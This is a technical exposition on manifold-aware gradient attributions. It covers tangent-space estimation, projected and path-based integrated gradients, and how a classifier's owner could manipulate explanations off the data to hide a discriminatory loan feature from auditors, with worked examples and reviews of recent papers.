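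An auditor has two defences in this example. One is to repeat the projection with slightly different estimates of the tax rate. At rates of 0.399, 0.4 and 0.401, the manipulated model's slope along the data is 1.1, 0.1 and −0.9, while the original model's is 0.1 every time. An explanation that changes this much is not usable, whatever the cause.

The other defence is to estimate the tax rate from many records. If recorded taxes have a typical error σ, fitting the rate to n applicants leaves an error of about σ/(m√n), where m is the root mean square of their incomes. The same noise limits the bank, which can use a multiple of at most about τ/σ if it wants scores to change by no more than τ. The error in the estimated slope is the product of the two,

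τ/(m√n)

and σ cancels. For τ = 0.1, m = 0.3 and 10,000 applicants, this is about 0.003, against a true slope of 0.1. With flat data and enough records, projection is therefore reliable even when the records are noisy.

The tangent space is harder to estimate when the data are curved, because a plane fitted to neighbours is tilted away from it even without noise. On the unit circle, a line from x to a neighbour separated by an angle α makes an angle of α/2 with the tangent. The error is proportional to the distance between neighbours, which shrinks only like n^(−1/d) for n points on a d-dimensional surface.

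Aamari and Levrard (2017), in *Non-Asymptotic Rates for Manifold, Tangent Space, and Curvature Estimation*, work out how much better an estimator can do. If the surface is k times differentiable, with known limits on its derivatives, the best achievable worst-case error is of the order

(1/n)^((k−1)/d)

A plane fit achieves this rate for k = 2. Smoother surfaces allow a faster rate, but only if the estimator fits curved polynomials. The rate does not depend on the number of pixels D. With MNIST's 60,000 training images and d = 30, the formula gives 0.69 for k = 2 and 0.48 for k = 3. The unknown constants make these values meaningless as absolute errors, but the rate is discouraging. Halving the error of a plane fit takes 2³⁰ (about a billion) times as many images at d = 30 and about 8,000 times as many at d = 13.

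Aamari and Levrard also show that smoothness alone is not enough. If two sheets of the surface can be arbitrarily close together, no estimator can determine which sheet the point x belongs to, and the worst-case expected error stays at ½ or more however many examples there are. Their positive results therefore assume a lower bound on the surface's reach, the largest distance within which every point has a single nearest point on the surface.

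Extra measurements at each point can help a little. *The Manifold-Index Model* (2026) uses data in which each point has several numerical responses, whose gradients span the tangent space. The average error is then of order n^(−2/(d + 4)), apart from logarithmic factors. For 60,000 points and d = 30 this gives 0.52, so the dimension still largely determines the error.

For images, a tilt in the estimated tangent space can cause a much larger error if someone exploits it. Suppose d = 30, D = 784 and the normal part of the gradient is five times as long as the tangential part, as it is for a random vector. Suppose also that each of the 30 estimated directions is tilted by an angle φ towards a different normal direction. If the normal part points in a random direction, about a fifth of its length lies along those 30 normal directions, and the projection has an error of about sin φ times the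 length of the true tangential part. An owner who knows the auditor's estimate can point the entire normal part along those directions, which makes the error five times larger. For a tilt of 10 degrees, the error is 17 per cent if the normal part points in a random direction and 87 per cent if the owner chooses the direction.

Anders and colleagues' first attack corresponds to the first case because it did not account for the projection. Their second attack could have exploited the tilt because its loss included the estimated projector.

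### Tangent spaces from generative models

Researchers can avoid training an autoencoder by using a large pretrained generative model. In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) take the decoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion and compute the singular vectors of its Jacobian, as Anders and colleagues did with their own decoders. The Jacobian still requires a lot of computation, so Peng, Han and colleagues restrict these experiments to face images of 64 × 64 pixels, where they consider the calculation tractable.

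The input gradients of two ordinary face classifiers had fractions in tangent space of about 0.15 and 0.18, only slightly higher than those of random vectors. Projection would therefore remove about 97 per cent of their squared length. The estimated surface has as many dimensions as the decoder's latent space (the space of its inputs z), whatever the true dimension of face images. If the latent space is too large, the projection may keep directions that are normal to the data.

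A diffusion model offers a way to avoid the Jacobian altogether. The corrections that Stanczuk and colleagues counted to estimate d come from its score, the gradient of the log-density of slightly noisy data. Let p_σ be the density of the data after adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The model's best estimate of the clean image is

v(x) = x + σ²∇log p_σ(x)

*Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (2026) explains that when the data lie on a flat surface through the origin, the score splits into a part along the surface and a perpendicular part, −(1 − P)x/σ². Multiplying the score by σ² and adding x gives v, and this cancels the normal part of x exactly. In a tangent direction where the data have a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation s, the derivative of v is s²/(s² + σ²), which is close to 1 when the noise is small. The Jacobian of v is therefore zero in normal directions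 and close to 1 in tangent directions, so it approximates the projection P.

*Landing with the Score* (2025) proves the corresponding result for curved surfaces. If the data have a density on the surface, then as σ approaches zero, v(x) approaches the nearest point π(x) and the Jacobian of v approaches P.

An auditor could therefore differentiate g(v(x)), the classifier's output for the denoised image, instead of g(x). By the chain rule, the result is approximately P∇g(x), and it takes only one additional forward and backward pass through the diffusion model. *An Empirical Study of Sampling Hyperparameters in Diffusion-Based Super-Resolution* (2025) describes this step for reconstructing sharp images from blurry ones, where passing a correction back through the denoised estimate keeps the correction from pushing the image off the data submanifold.

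The noise level has to be very small when the normal slope is large. For data spread evenly around the unit circle, the Jacobian of v retains about σ²/2 of any radial slope. With a radial slope of 1,000 and σ = 0.1, the projected explanation of x₁ still has a radial part of 5, while its tangential part is at most 1. Reducing σ to 0.01 shrinks the radial part to 0.05. But the score grows without limit as σ approaches zero, so the network has more difficulty learning it at the small noise levels the auditor needs.

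*Diffeomorphic Optimization* (2026) also uses singular vectors. It decomposes the Jacobian of a diffusion or flow-matching model (a related kind of generator) and discards the directions with small singular values, because the model compresses the data along them.

*GeoEdit* (2026) estimates the tangent space without a Jacobian. It slightly perturbs the random input that the diffusion model turns into an image, generates an image from each perturbed input, and finds the main directions in which these images differ. Like the method of Anders and colleagues, it fits a plane to neighbouring points, but its neighbours are generated and can be much closer together than real photographs. The estimate's guaranteed accuracy improves when the neighbours differ more along the surface, and worsens when the surface is more curved or the finite step size causes larger errors.

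Tangent-space estimates have mostly been tested on simple shapes, because the true tangent space of a photograph is unknown. *Estimation of Riemannian Quantities from Noisy Data via Density Derivatives* (2026) estimates the tangent planes of a doughnut-shaped surface in three dimensions from the second derivatives of the log-density. The method remained effective with only 300 points, and its error stayed well below 45 degrees for moderate noise. A threshold of 45 degrees is lenient, since a tilt of 0.05 degrees reversed the sign of two weights in the loan example.

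*Manifold Diffusion Geometry* (2024) estimates the tangent space using heat flow between data points rather than a generative model. Its estimates were about as accurate as those of other methods on dense, clean data and significantly more accurate on sparse, noisy data. These results don't establish whether estimates for photographs are accurate enough to stop a classifier's owner from manipulating explanations by choosing its gradient.

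### Agreement at isolated points

The invariance proof assumes that two classifiers agree everywhere on S, but with a dataset we can check their agreement only at isolated points. Agreement at those points does not determine even the tangential part of the gradient.

Suppose that the bank rounds incomes to the nearest thousandth of the highest income. It can then add

(a/2000π) · sin(2000π × income)

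to its logit. This term is zero for every rounded income but has the slope a there. With a = 100, the term never exceeds 0.016, yet the projected explanation of the original model changes from (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) to about (0.9, 86, 35). Gender's share falls below 1 per cent.

Hiding the weight on gender is even easier, because gender takes only two values. The bank can replace 0.9 × gender with

0.45 × (3 × gender − gender³)

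This equals 0.9 for men and −0.9 for women, so every score stays the same. Its derivative, 1.35 × (1 − gender²), is zero for both. The projected explanation becomes (0, 0.086, 0.034), which gives gender no weight. This classifier isn't steep anywhere near a real applicant, so adding small amounts of noise wouldn't expose it.

The problem is that the auditor projects onto a plane, while the real applicants lie on two lines within it. Projecting onto those lines would be worse, because gender would then be a normal direction and disappear from every model's explanation, including the original's. For a feature with two values, the auditor should compare the outputs for those values directly. The man scores 1.8 points higher than a woman with the same income, whichever formula the bank uses.

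For continuous features, a limit on curvature closes the gap. Suppose that two classifiers agree at x and at another data point a distance s away in the tangent direction u. If the second derivative of their difference along u is at most κ in size, a Taylor expansion gives

|(∇g − ∇g̃) · u| ≤ κs/2

With s = 0.001 and κ = 10, the two slopes can differ by at most 0.005. This limit does not apply to the income ripple, because its second derivative reaches about 630,000. Image data points are much further apart, and at d = 30, doubling the dataset reduces the distance between neighbours by only about 2 per cent. An auditor who relies on projection for images therefore also assumes that the classifier is smooth between data points.

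### The choice of units

The bank could record tax in units ten times smaller, so that tax is 4 × income instead of 0.4 × income. The applicants and their scores stay the same, but the normal direction changes from (0, 0.4, −1) to (0, 4, −1). Projecting the original gradient now gives (0.9, 0.006, 0.024) instead of (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), so tax now matters more than income in the explanation.

Both projections describe the data correctly. When income rises by one unit, tax rises with it, and the logit increases by 0.086 + 0.4 × 0.034 ≈ 0.1 in the first case and by 0.006 + 4 × 0.024 ≈ 0.1 in the second. The scores of real applicants determine only this combined effect. Projection divides it between the two features according to which directions count as perpendicular, which depends on how we measure distance.

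A dishonest bank can exploit this without changing its model. Suppose it adds a form of address to its records, coded 100 for Mr and −100 for Ms, and gives this feature a weight of zero. The projection then spreads gender's 0.9 along the direction (1, 100), which leaves 0.00009 for gender and 0.009 for the form of address. Both now look less important than income, which has 0.086.

Multiplying the projected gradient by the feature values corrects most of the distortion, because the form of address then gets 100 × 0.009 = 0.9 for a man. An auditor could instead divide every feature by its standard deviation before projecting, which gives gender and the form of address 0.45 each. The explanation then no longer depends on the units, but it does depend on which applicants the auditor used to calculate the standard deviations. Duplicate features can also still dilute the relevance, since nine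 extra copies of gender would reduce the weight on each copy to 0.09. To correct for this, the auditor would have to add up the relevance of features that always vary together.

The problem is less severe for images, because all pixels have the same unit and rescaling them together doesn't change the direction of the projected gradient. But changing the colour encoding can still change which directions are perpendicular.

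### Explanations from nearby data points

An alternative is to compare the classifier's outputs at nearby points on S, without estimating a tangent plane. *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2025) does this by combining a diffusion model with ensemble Kalman filters, which use a cloud of samples to estimate how an output depends on an input. The method doesn't need access to the classifier's internals.

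Let x₁, …, x_K be images on S close to x, with the mean x̄ and the covariance matrix

C = (1/K) Σ (xₖ − x̄)(xₖ − x̄)ᵀ

Multiplying C by any vector gives a weighted sum of the differences xₖ − x̄. These differences lie approximately in the tangent space if S is nearly flat across the cloud (proof in the supplementary material), so C∇g does too. Unlike the projector P, C gives more weight to directions in which the cloud is wider. But both matrices remove the normal part of a gradient, so two classifiers that agree on S get the same result.

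To first order, g(xₖ) − ḡ equals (xₖ − x̄) · ∇g, where ḡ is the mean output. Therefore

C∇g ≈ (1/K) Σ (g(xₖ) − ḡ)(xₖ − x̄)

The right side uses only the classifier's outputs on S, so it is the same for classifiers that agree there, even if S is curved. In the bank example, suppose gender and income are independent and income has a standard deviation of 0.2. If the cloud consists of all applicants, the result is (0.9, 0.004, 0.0016) for both the original and manipulated models.

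This formula also handles the other manipulations better than a projected derivative does. The cubic term in gender gives the same result as the original, since the cloud contains both men and women. The income ripple has little effect on a cloud much wider than 0.001. Recording tax in smaller units multiplies the third entry by ten, whatever the amount of tax, and does not change the others.

The result depends on the choice of cloud, and the sampled images must lie very close to S. At a multiple of 1,000, a deviation of only 0.001 in recorded tax changes the manipulated logit by 1. Kim and colleagues report state-of-the-art results for both feature attribution and counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change to get a different label. Good results on such benchmarks don't show that the method resists a classifier built to exploit errors in the samples.

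Projection is much simpler when the surface is known exactly. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (Bin Zaqy and Bent, 2026) applies it to the outputs of networks instead of their inputs. For example, a network that estimates where a person is looking produces a vector z, but only its direction p = z/‖z‖ matters. The possible directions form a sphere, and the projector onto its tangent space at p is 1 − ppᵀ, so the tangent space does not have to be estimated.

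In the artificial tasks, explanations of the raw outputs assigned up to 72 per cent of the relevance to a part of the image that could affect only the length of z. On photographs of eyes, deleting the 10 per cent of pixels that the projected explanation ranked highest moved the predicted gaze 44 per cent further than deleting the 10 per cent that the ordinary explanation ranked highest.

Their results for estimating the orientation of objects also show that invariance alone does not make an explanation useful. Deleting the pixels found by an explanation that took every possible change of orientation into account turned the prediction by 14.1 degrees more, on average, than deleting those found by the ordinary explanation. Another explanation, which was equally unaffected by the discarded part of the output but summarised the orientation in a single number, improved on the ordinary one by only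 0.3 degrees.

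## Integrated gradients and paths that leave the data

The result of integrated gradients depends on how the classifier behaves all along the line from the baseline to the input. If the data manifold S is curved, most of this line lies off S, where the data don't constrain the classifier.

On the unit circle, for example, the line from the baseline (1, 0) to the input (0, 1) meets the circle only at its ends. The line's midpoint is 0.29 from the circle, and 79 per cent of the line is more than 0.1 away. For the function g = x₁, integrated gradients gives (−1, 0), because the output depends only on the first feature, which falls by 1. The function h = x₁ + 50(x₁² + x₂² − 1) equals g everywhere on the circle, but its attributions are (−51, 50).

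Adding noise to the data would expose h because it is steep near the circle. But the owner could also leave the classifier untouched near the data and add the term

s · φ(r) · (x₁ + x₂ − 1)

where r is the distance from the centre and φ is a smooth weight that is 1 for r below 0.8 and 0 for r above 0.9. This term is zero along the whole line, where x₁ + x₂ = 1, but its gradient there is sφ(r) × (1, 1). It lowers the first attribution and raises the second by the same amount, which is proportional to s. The outputs along the line stay the same, and so does everything within 0.1 of the circle.

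In the plane, this trick works for only one line at a time, but with more features the owner can use it for nearly all inputs at once. The lines from a fixed baseline to the points of S fill a surface of at most d + 1 dimensions. The owner can therefore choose the gradient in at least D − d − 1 directions, except close to the baseline, where the lines meet. For MNIST with d = 30, that is at least 753 of the 784 directions.

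### What completeness protects

By completeness, the attributions sum to g(x) − g(x′). A manipulation that preserves the outputs at x and x′ can therefore move relevance between features but can't change the total. In the circle example, the attributions of g and h both sum to −1.

In the loan example, consider a man with an income of 0.3 who pays 0.12 in tax, and a baseline of zero for every feature:

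| Model | Gender | Income | Tax | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Manipulated | 0.9 | 120.03 | −120 | 0.93 |

Gender's share of the summed absolute values falls from 97 to 0.4 per cent, although the total is correct. The whole path lies on the applicants' plane, because every point (t, 0.3t, 0.12t) on it satisfies the tax rule. Keeping the path on S is therefore not enough to prevent manipulation.

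The total attribution is safe from manipulation only if the data determine the classifier's output at the baseline. No real applicant has a gender of 0, so the bank can choose the score there. Suppose it adds −0.9 × (1 − gender²) to its original logit. This term is zero for men and women but −0.9 at the baseline. For a woman with an income of 0.3, the attributions change from (−0.9, 0.03, 0) to (0, 0.03, 0), and their sum changes from −0.87 to 0.03. Explanations for women then attribute nothing to gender, although it still lowers their scores.

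An auditor can prevent this by using a real applicant as the baseline. If the baseline is a man with the woman's income and tax, only gender changes along the line, so income and tax get zero attribution. By completeness, gender then gets the entire difference of −1.8, however the model behaves away from real applicants.

A black image, the usual baseline for image classifiers, has the same weakness as a gender of 0 because it is rarely a typical image. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, advises developers to check that the baseline's score is near zero. It warns that this isn't sufficient, because a slightly altered picture of a microscope can also score zero for "elephant", so the baseline should also contain no signal of its own. Neither condition stops a classifier's dishonest owner from choosing how it behaves at and around a black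 image.

### Projecting the gradient at every point

Integrated gradients is a special case of a path attribution. For any smooth path γ(t) from x′ to x, feature i gets

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γ̇ᵢ(t) dt

where γ̇(t) is the path's velocity. These attributions are complete for every path.

If γ stays on S, replacing ∇g with its tangential part P∇g at each point makes the attributions immune to manipulation off the data, because the values of g on S determine P∇g. It also preserves completeness. The velocity is tangent to S, so Pγ̇ = γ̇ and

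Σᵢ Aᵢ = ∫ P∇g · γ̇ dt = ∫ ∇g · Pγ̇ dt = ∫ ∇g · γ̇ dt = g(x) − g(x′)

In the loan example, the projected gradient of both models is (0.9, 0.086, 0.034). Multiplying it by the man's features gives about (0.9, 0.026, 0.004), which still sums to 0.93.

On the circle, the path has to follow the arc from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Without projection, the attributions of h along the arc are (−51, 50), the same as along the straight line. With projection, both g and h get (−2/3, −1/3). The second feature now gets a third of the relevance, although g doesn't use it, because the two features can only change together on the circle.

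Anders and colleagues define projected integrated gradients with a separate projector for each point, but keep the straight path. They note that points on this path may not lie on S, so there may be no tangent space to project onto. In practice, they therefore use the projector at the input x for the whole path, and report that this made explanations more robust.

This makes no difference on a flat surface, where the projector is the same everywhere, but on a curved surface it can lose both guarantees. The tangent direction at the input (0, 1) is (1, 0), so the fixed projector keeps only the first component of every gradient. Integrating along the straight line then gives (−1, 0) for g and (−51, 0) for h, so the two explanations differ and the one for h no longer sums to −1.

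Another option is to apply ordinary integrated gradients to g(π(x)), the function that moves each input to the nearest point of S before classifying it. If every point on the line from x′ to x has a single nearest point in S, the attributions depend only on g's values on S and sum to g(π(x)) − g(π(x′)). For the circle, this gives about (−0.62, −0.38) for both g and h. This differs from (−2/3, −1/3), so more than one explanation can resist manipulation.

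### Paths through a generative model

Most later methods change the path and leave the gradient unprojected. This can't help in the loan example. If the logit is linear with weights wᵢ, the derivative is constant and every path from x′ to x gives

Aᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

With a zero baseline, every such method therefore gives (0.9, 120.03, −120) for the manipulated model. Changing the path can help only against manipulations confined to regions the new path avoids, such as the hidden term inside the circle.

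Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, follow the shortest path along an estimate of S. They train a variational autoencoder (VAE), a kind of autoencoder that can also generate new images. The matrix JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian of the VAE's decoder, measures how far the image moves when the decoder's input z (the latent code) changes slightly. This matrix defines lengths in the latent space, and the shortest path under these lengths is called a geodesic.

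To find it, Zaher and colleagues place points z₀, …, z_T on the straight line between the latent codes of the baseline and the input. Keeping the two ends fixed, they move the others by gradient descent to minimise

Σᵢ ‖decoder(zᵢ₊₁) − decoder(zᵢ)‖²

The sum is smallest when the decoded images are evenly spaced along the shortest possible path. At the minimum, each image can differ from the average of its two neighbours only in directions normal to the decoder's surface. The method requires training a VAE and then running a search of up to 300 iterations for each explained image. Zaher and colleagues list both requirements as limitations.

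A VAE doesn't normally produce a completely black image, so all-black and all-white images were added to its training data, which in effect makes the baseline part of the surface. The VAE's latent codes have 9,216 entries for images of 110,592 numbers, so the surface may have far more dimensions than the true S.

They tested the method on photographs of pets and flowers. They measured sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation under a small change of input, and infidelity, the average squared error when the attributions predict how altering the input changes the output. Lower is better for both:

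| Method | Sensitivity, pets | Infidelity, pets | Sensitivity, flowers | Infidelity, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 | 7.65 | 0.74 | 15.26 |
| Integrated gradients averaged over noisy inputs | 0.42 | 4.30 | 0.38 | 9.81 |
| Manifold Integrated Gradients | 0.17 | 1.86 | 0.21 | 3.46 |

Zaher and colleagues also altered images so that ordinary integrated gradients would produce another image's explanation. The structural similarity between the explanations before and after this attack was 0.35 to 0.48 for integrated gradients and 0.71 to 0.91 for their method. This comparison favours their method because the attack targeted ordinary integrated gradients. They acknowledge that new attacks could target their method.

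Passing an altered image through the VAE also removes some of the alteration. They didn't test integrated gradients on images cleaned this way, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the geodesic. They also didn't test manipulated classifiers.

Some methods reduce computation by not searching for a geodesic. Enhanced Integrated Gradients follows a straight line in the latent space. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) describes Latent Integrated Gradients, which uses a generative adversarial network. Its baseline is a realistic edit of the input for which the classifier's output is close to zero.

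The published formula for Latent Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient along the path by the total change in each pixel. On a curved path, this can break completeness. For the function x₂² and evenly spaced points on the arc from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the attributions sum to 4/π (about 1.27), but the output changes by 1. A correct calculation multiplies each gradient by the pixel's change in that step and sums the products.

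### Guided paths in latent space

Some methods also use the classifier's gradient to choose the path. Guided Integrated Gradients moves the pixels with the smallest gradients first, to avoid accumulating large and noisy gradients. *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing only selected pixels generally pushes an image off the data.

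The argument uses the reach τ of S, which limits how sharply S can bend. If a step of length s leads from one point of S to another, its normal part is at most s²/(2τ). On the unit circle, where τ = 1, the normal part is exactly s²/2. Changing a few pixels usually gives a normal part proportional to s, which exceeds this limit when s is small.

They therefore apply the same idea to the latent code:

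1. Decode the current code z and compute the derivative of the classifier's output with respect to each entry of z.
2. Select the entries with the smallest derivatives, for example the lowest 5 or 10 per cent.
3. Move these entries towards the input's latent code, decode again and repeat.
4. Multiply the pixel gradient at each decoded image by the change in pixels to the next one, and add up the products.

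The derivatives in step 1 equal Jᵀ∇g. If the decoder's surface is exactly S, the columns of J are tangent to S, so the derivatives don't depend on the normal part of the gradient. An original and a manipulated classifier that agree on S would therefore get the same path. But step 4 uses the full pixel gradient, so the manipulation still affects the explanation. Kim, Lim and colleagues could avoid this by projecting that gradient onto the columns of J, which would require computing those columns for each decoded image.

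Step 4 is complete only in the limit of small steps. For h, 100 equal steps along the arc give a total of about −2.2 instead of −1, because each straight step points slightly inwards from the tangent and h is steep in that direction. For g, the total is exactly −1 with any number of steps. A total that differs from the change in output can therefore indicate a steep slope in the normal direction.

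To compare methods, they recorded the classifier's confidence while revealing the pixels in order of relevance, and again while removing them. The DiffID score is the area under the first curve minus the area under the second, so higher is better. The scores for ResNet18 were:

| Method | Pets | Flowers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.379 | 0.177 | 0.136 |
| Enhanced Integrated Gradients | 0.360 | 0.170 | 0.133 |
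| Manifold Integrated Gradients | 0.349 | 0.167 | 0.152 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.363 | 0.189 | 0.254 |
| Manifold-aligned guided version | 0.464 | 0.239 | 0.271 |

Across three classifiers and three datasets, the new method had the best score in eight of nine cases. Manifold Integrated Gradients scored below ordinary integrated gradients in eight of the nine. Zaher and colleagues trained their classifiers on images reconstructed by the VAE, which may partly explain why their results were better. Either way, I don't think a path closer to the data is enough to improve an explanation. The DiffID score also has a weakness, since partly deleted images lie off the data too.

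The new method uses a pretrained VAE and needs a forward and backward pass through both the decoder and the classifier at each step. Choosing a good VAE isn't straightforward, because the one with the smallest reconstruction error on ImageNet gave the lowest DiffID score of the four tested, and the two measures correlated only moderately across all tests. The evaluation covered how well the explanations identify important pixels and how realistic the images along the path look, but not resistance to manipulated classifiers.

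### Paths of least resistance

*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) also uses geodesics, but defines distance using the classifier rather than the data. The length of a small step δ is |∇g · δ|, the size of the resulting change in output, so the shortest path avoids unnecessary changes in output. This definition does not require the path to stay near S.

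The motivating example is a classifier that separates two crescent-shaped clusters of points in the plane. Its output is almost flat except at the boundary between them. Some straight lines from the baseline follow this boundary for a long way, which gives one feature a large positive attribution and the other a large negative one. This is consistent with completeness because the two attributions nearly cancel.

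They therefore propose a further condition, no-cancellation completeness:

Σᵢ |Aᵢ| = |g(x) − g(x′)|

The bank's original model satisfies it for the man in the table. For the manipulated model, the left side is 240.93 and the right side is 0.93. An auditor could use such a gap as a warning, although a model that hasn't been manipulated can also have one, for instance if income helps an applicant and debt hurts.

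Salek and Enguehard state a theorem that a path satisfies this condition exactly when it is a geodesic under their distances. The theorem fails for the bank's manipulated model. The model's output rises steadily along the straight line, so no path can be shorter and the line is a geodesic. But the model's attributions are the same along every path, and they don't satisfy the condition.

Geodesic integrated gradients approximates the geodesic in two ways. For data with few features, it connects each sampled point to its nearest neighbours, weights each connection by its length and the average gradient along it, and finds the route from the baseline to the input with the lowest total weight. With 5 neighbours and 10 gradient evaluations per connection, this takes about 50 gradients per input, as many as integrated gradients with 50 steps, plus the search for the route. Images would need too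 many sampled points, so for them the method starts from the straight line and optimises a path that balances staying close to this line against avoiding large gradients. This requires a separate optimisation for each image and a suitable setting for the balance.

The method was evaluated on the crescents and on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs. The Pascal VOC experiment measured how much the classifier's confidence falls when the highest-ranked pixels are masked. The method outperformed the others tested, including integrated gradients. But this experiment doesn't test resistance to a dishonest owner, who could influence the path by changing the classifier's gradient off the data.

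*Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) mentions another variant, Riemannian IG, which treats the manifold as a space that needn't lie inside a larger one. Without a surrounding space, there are no normal directions to manipulate. There are also no pixels, so the attributions have to refer to coordinates on the manifold.

### Choosing the baseline by tangent alignment

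Simpson, Costanza and colleagues (2025), in *Tangentially Aligned Integrated Gradients for User-Friendly Explanations*, keep the straight path but choose the baseline so that the explanation lies in the tangent space at the input. They rely on the hypothesis of Bordt and colleagues that such explanations are more meaningful. Using gradient descent, they look for the baseline x′ that minimises

½ ‖(1 − P) IG(x, x′)‖²

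where P is the projector at the input x, estimated with an autoencoder. The baseline x′ = x would reduce this to zero but gives an explanation of zero, so they exclude it. Baselines very close to x have nearly the same problem, because the normal part shrinks along with the whole explanation. Maximising the tangential share of the squared length would avoid this.

The conditions that are supposed to guarantee perfect alignment only ensure that no nearby baseline gives a smaller normal part, which could still be well above zero.

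In the experiments, the tangential share was consistently high with the optimised baseline. For three example images, it was 0.92 to 0.95, compared with 0.06 to 0.24 for a baseline of zero. Baselines made from random noise or from the most distant image in the dataset also gave low shares.

The paper reports that the standard baselines do worse than chance on CIFAR-10, but this may be due to a mismatched comparison. It defines the share with squared lengths and compares it with √(d/D), the chance level for unsquared lengths. With d = 144 and D = 3,072, the chance level is 0.22 for unsquared lengths but only 0.05 for squared ones.

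Each step of gradient descent requires computing integrated gradients and its derivative with respect to the baseline, so one explanation takes many times as much computation as usual. Simpson and colleagues measured only alignment with the tangent space. They did not test manipulated models or check whether the highlighted pixels affect the classifier's output.

An explanation can lie entirely in the tangent space and still be misleading. With the baseline (0, 0, 0.168), a person with no income who pays tax, the manipulated model's attributions for the man with an income of 0.3 are (0.9, 120.03, 48.01). These are tangent to the applicants' plane, because 48.01 is 0.4 times 120.03, but gender's share of the total attribution is only 0.5 per cent.

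Simpson and colleagues define the baseline as a point on S, which rules out this example, although ordinary gradient descent on the feature values wouldn't keep the baseline on S. If the baseline satisfies the tax rule, then for both the original and manipulated models, perfect alignment requires it to have the same income as the applicant. If the baseline is also a woman, integrated gradients gives (1.8, 0, 0) for both models, which exposes the discrimination but doesn't show the effect of income.

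Other methods are designed to depend less on a single baseline. *FRInGe* (2026) describes Expected Gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines, typically drawn from the data. In the loan example, the data determine the model's score at each of these baselines, so the bank can no longer change the total by changing the score at a gender of 0. But because the logit is linear, the large attributions for income and tax cancel across baselines only if the applicant's income equals the average. *FRInGe* itself defines the reference point as a distribution over predicted classes instead of an image, so the user doesn't have to decide which image contains no signal.

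## How training determines the normal part of the gradient

Unless a developer deliberately manipulates it, the normal part of a classifier's gradient depends on the random starting weights, the training algorithm and any penalty in the loss, and it is often much longer than the tangential part.

### Weights that gradient descent cannot change

Suppose the bank fits the weights w of its linear logit w · x by gradient descent instead of choosing them itself. By the chain rule, the derivative of one applicant's loss with respect to w is a multiple of that applicant's feature vector, so each step adds multiples of applicants' feature vectors to w. For every applicant, 0.4 × income − tax is zero, so training never changes the same combination of the weights, 0.4 × (weight on income) − (weight on tax).

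If all the weights start at zero, this combination stays at zero, and a model that reproduces the original scores has the weights (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), the same as the projected gradient. If the random starting weights are instead 0.5 for income and −0.3 for tax, the combination starts at 0.5 and stays there, and a model with the same scores has the weights (0.9, 0.26, −0.40). Tax then appears to count heavily against an applicant, although nobody at the bank intended this.

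Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extend this argument to a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units,

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ · x)

They assume the data lie in a flat d-dimensional subspace through the origin. Training changes only the first-layer weights wᵢ, whose entries start as independent Gaussian random numbers with variance 1/D. The output weights uᵢ stay fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m. As in the linear case, the derivative of the loss with respect to wᵢ is a weighted sum of training inputs, so the part of each wᵢ normal to the subspace keeps its starting value.

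The proof covers full-batch and stochastic gradient descent. It doesn't carry over to Adam, a variant that rescales each weight's update separately, because this rescaling can move the update out of the data subspace.

At a data point x, the input gradient is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the k units that are switched on. Since x has no normal part, the tangential part of wᵢ alone decides whether unit i is on. The normal part of the gradient is therefore a sum of k random vectors that training has never touched. Its squared length is on average

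(k/m) · (D − d)/D

With half the units on, D = 784 and d = 30, the typical length is 0.69. Melamed and colleagues prove that the length is very likely to be at least √(k(D − d)/(2mD)), and they prove an upper bound of twice this value. In the example, the bounds are 0.49 and 0.98.

### From leftover weights to adversarial examples

A large normal gradient makes a classifier easy to fool with an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Suppose the network's output for an image is 5, and the sign of the output decides the class. With a normal gradient of length 0.69, a step of length 5/0.69, or about 7, in the right normal direction brings the output to zero, to first order. If pixel values are typically around 1 in size, an image with 784 pixels has a length of 28, so the step changes each pixel by about 0.26. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values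 and a length of 388, so a step of about the same length changes each value by about 0.018.

This estimate could fail because units switch on and off as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues therefore prove separately that a short adversarial step exists. They add up the normal parts of the weight vectors of all units with negative output weights (negative units), then subtract those of all units with positive output weights (positive units). Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so moving in this combined direction raises the input to every negative unit and lowers the input to every positive unit. This lowers the output, and moving the opposite way raises it. The same direction works for every data point, and only the length of the step depends on the point.

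The proof needs many more normal directions than hidden units, specifically

D − d ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²D)

With D = 784 and d = 30, the condition allows at most three hidden units. Melamed and colleagues call it a technical limitation of their proof. The result on the gradient's length doesn't depend on the condition.

### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

The normal part of the gradient comes from the starting weights, so it shrinks in proportion to them. For images with D = 784 pixels, starting weights about 40 times smaller than usual would limit the normal part to 1/√D, or 0.036.

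Melamed and colleagues tested this on three-layer networks, using points from a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space and MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. For 200 random points, they measured how far an attack had to move each point to change its label. Smaller starting weights in the first layer increased this distance for attacks in normal directions and for unrestricted attacks, but had almost no effect on it for attacks along the data.

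Weight decay also shrinks the normal part, but slowly. At each step, it multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. The loss keeps restoring the tangential part of the weights, because the predictions depend on it, but nothing restores the normal part. After T steps, the normal part is

(1 − ηλ)ᵀ

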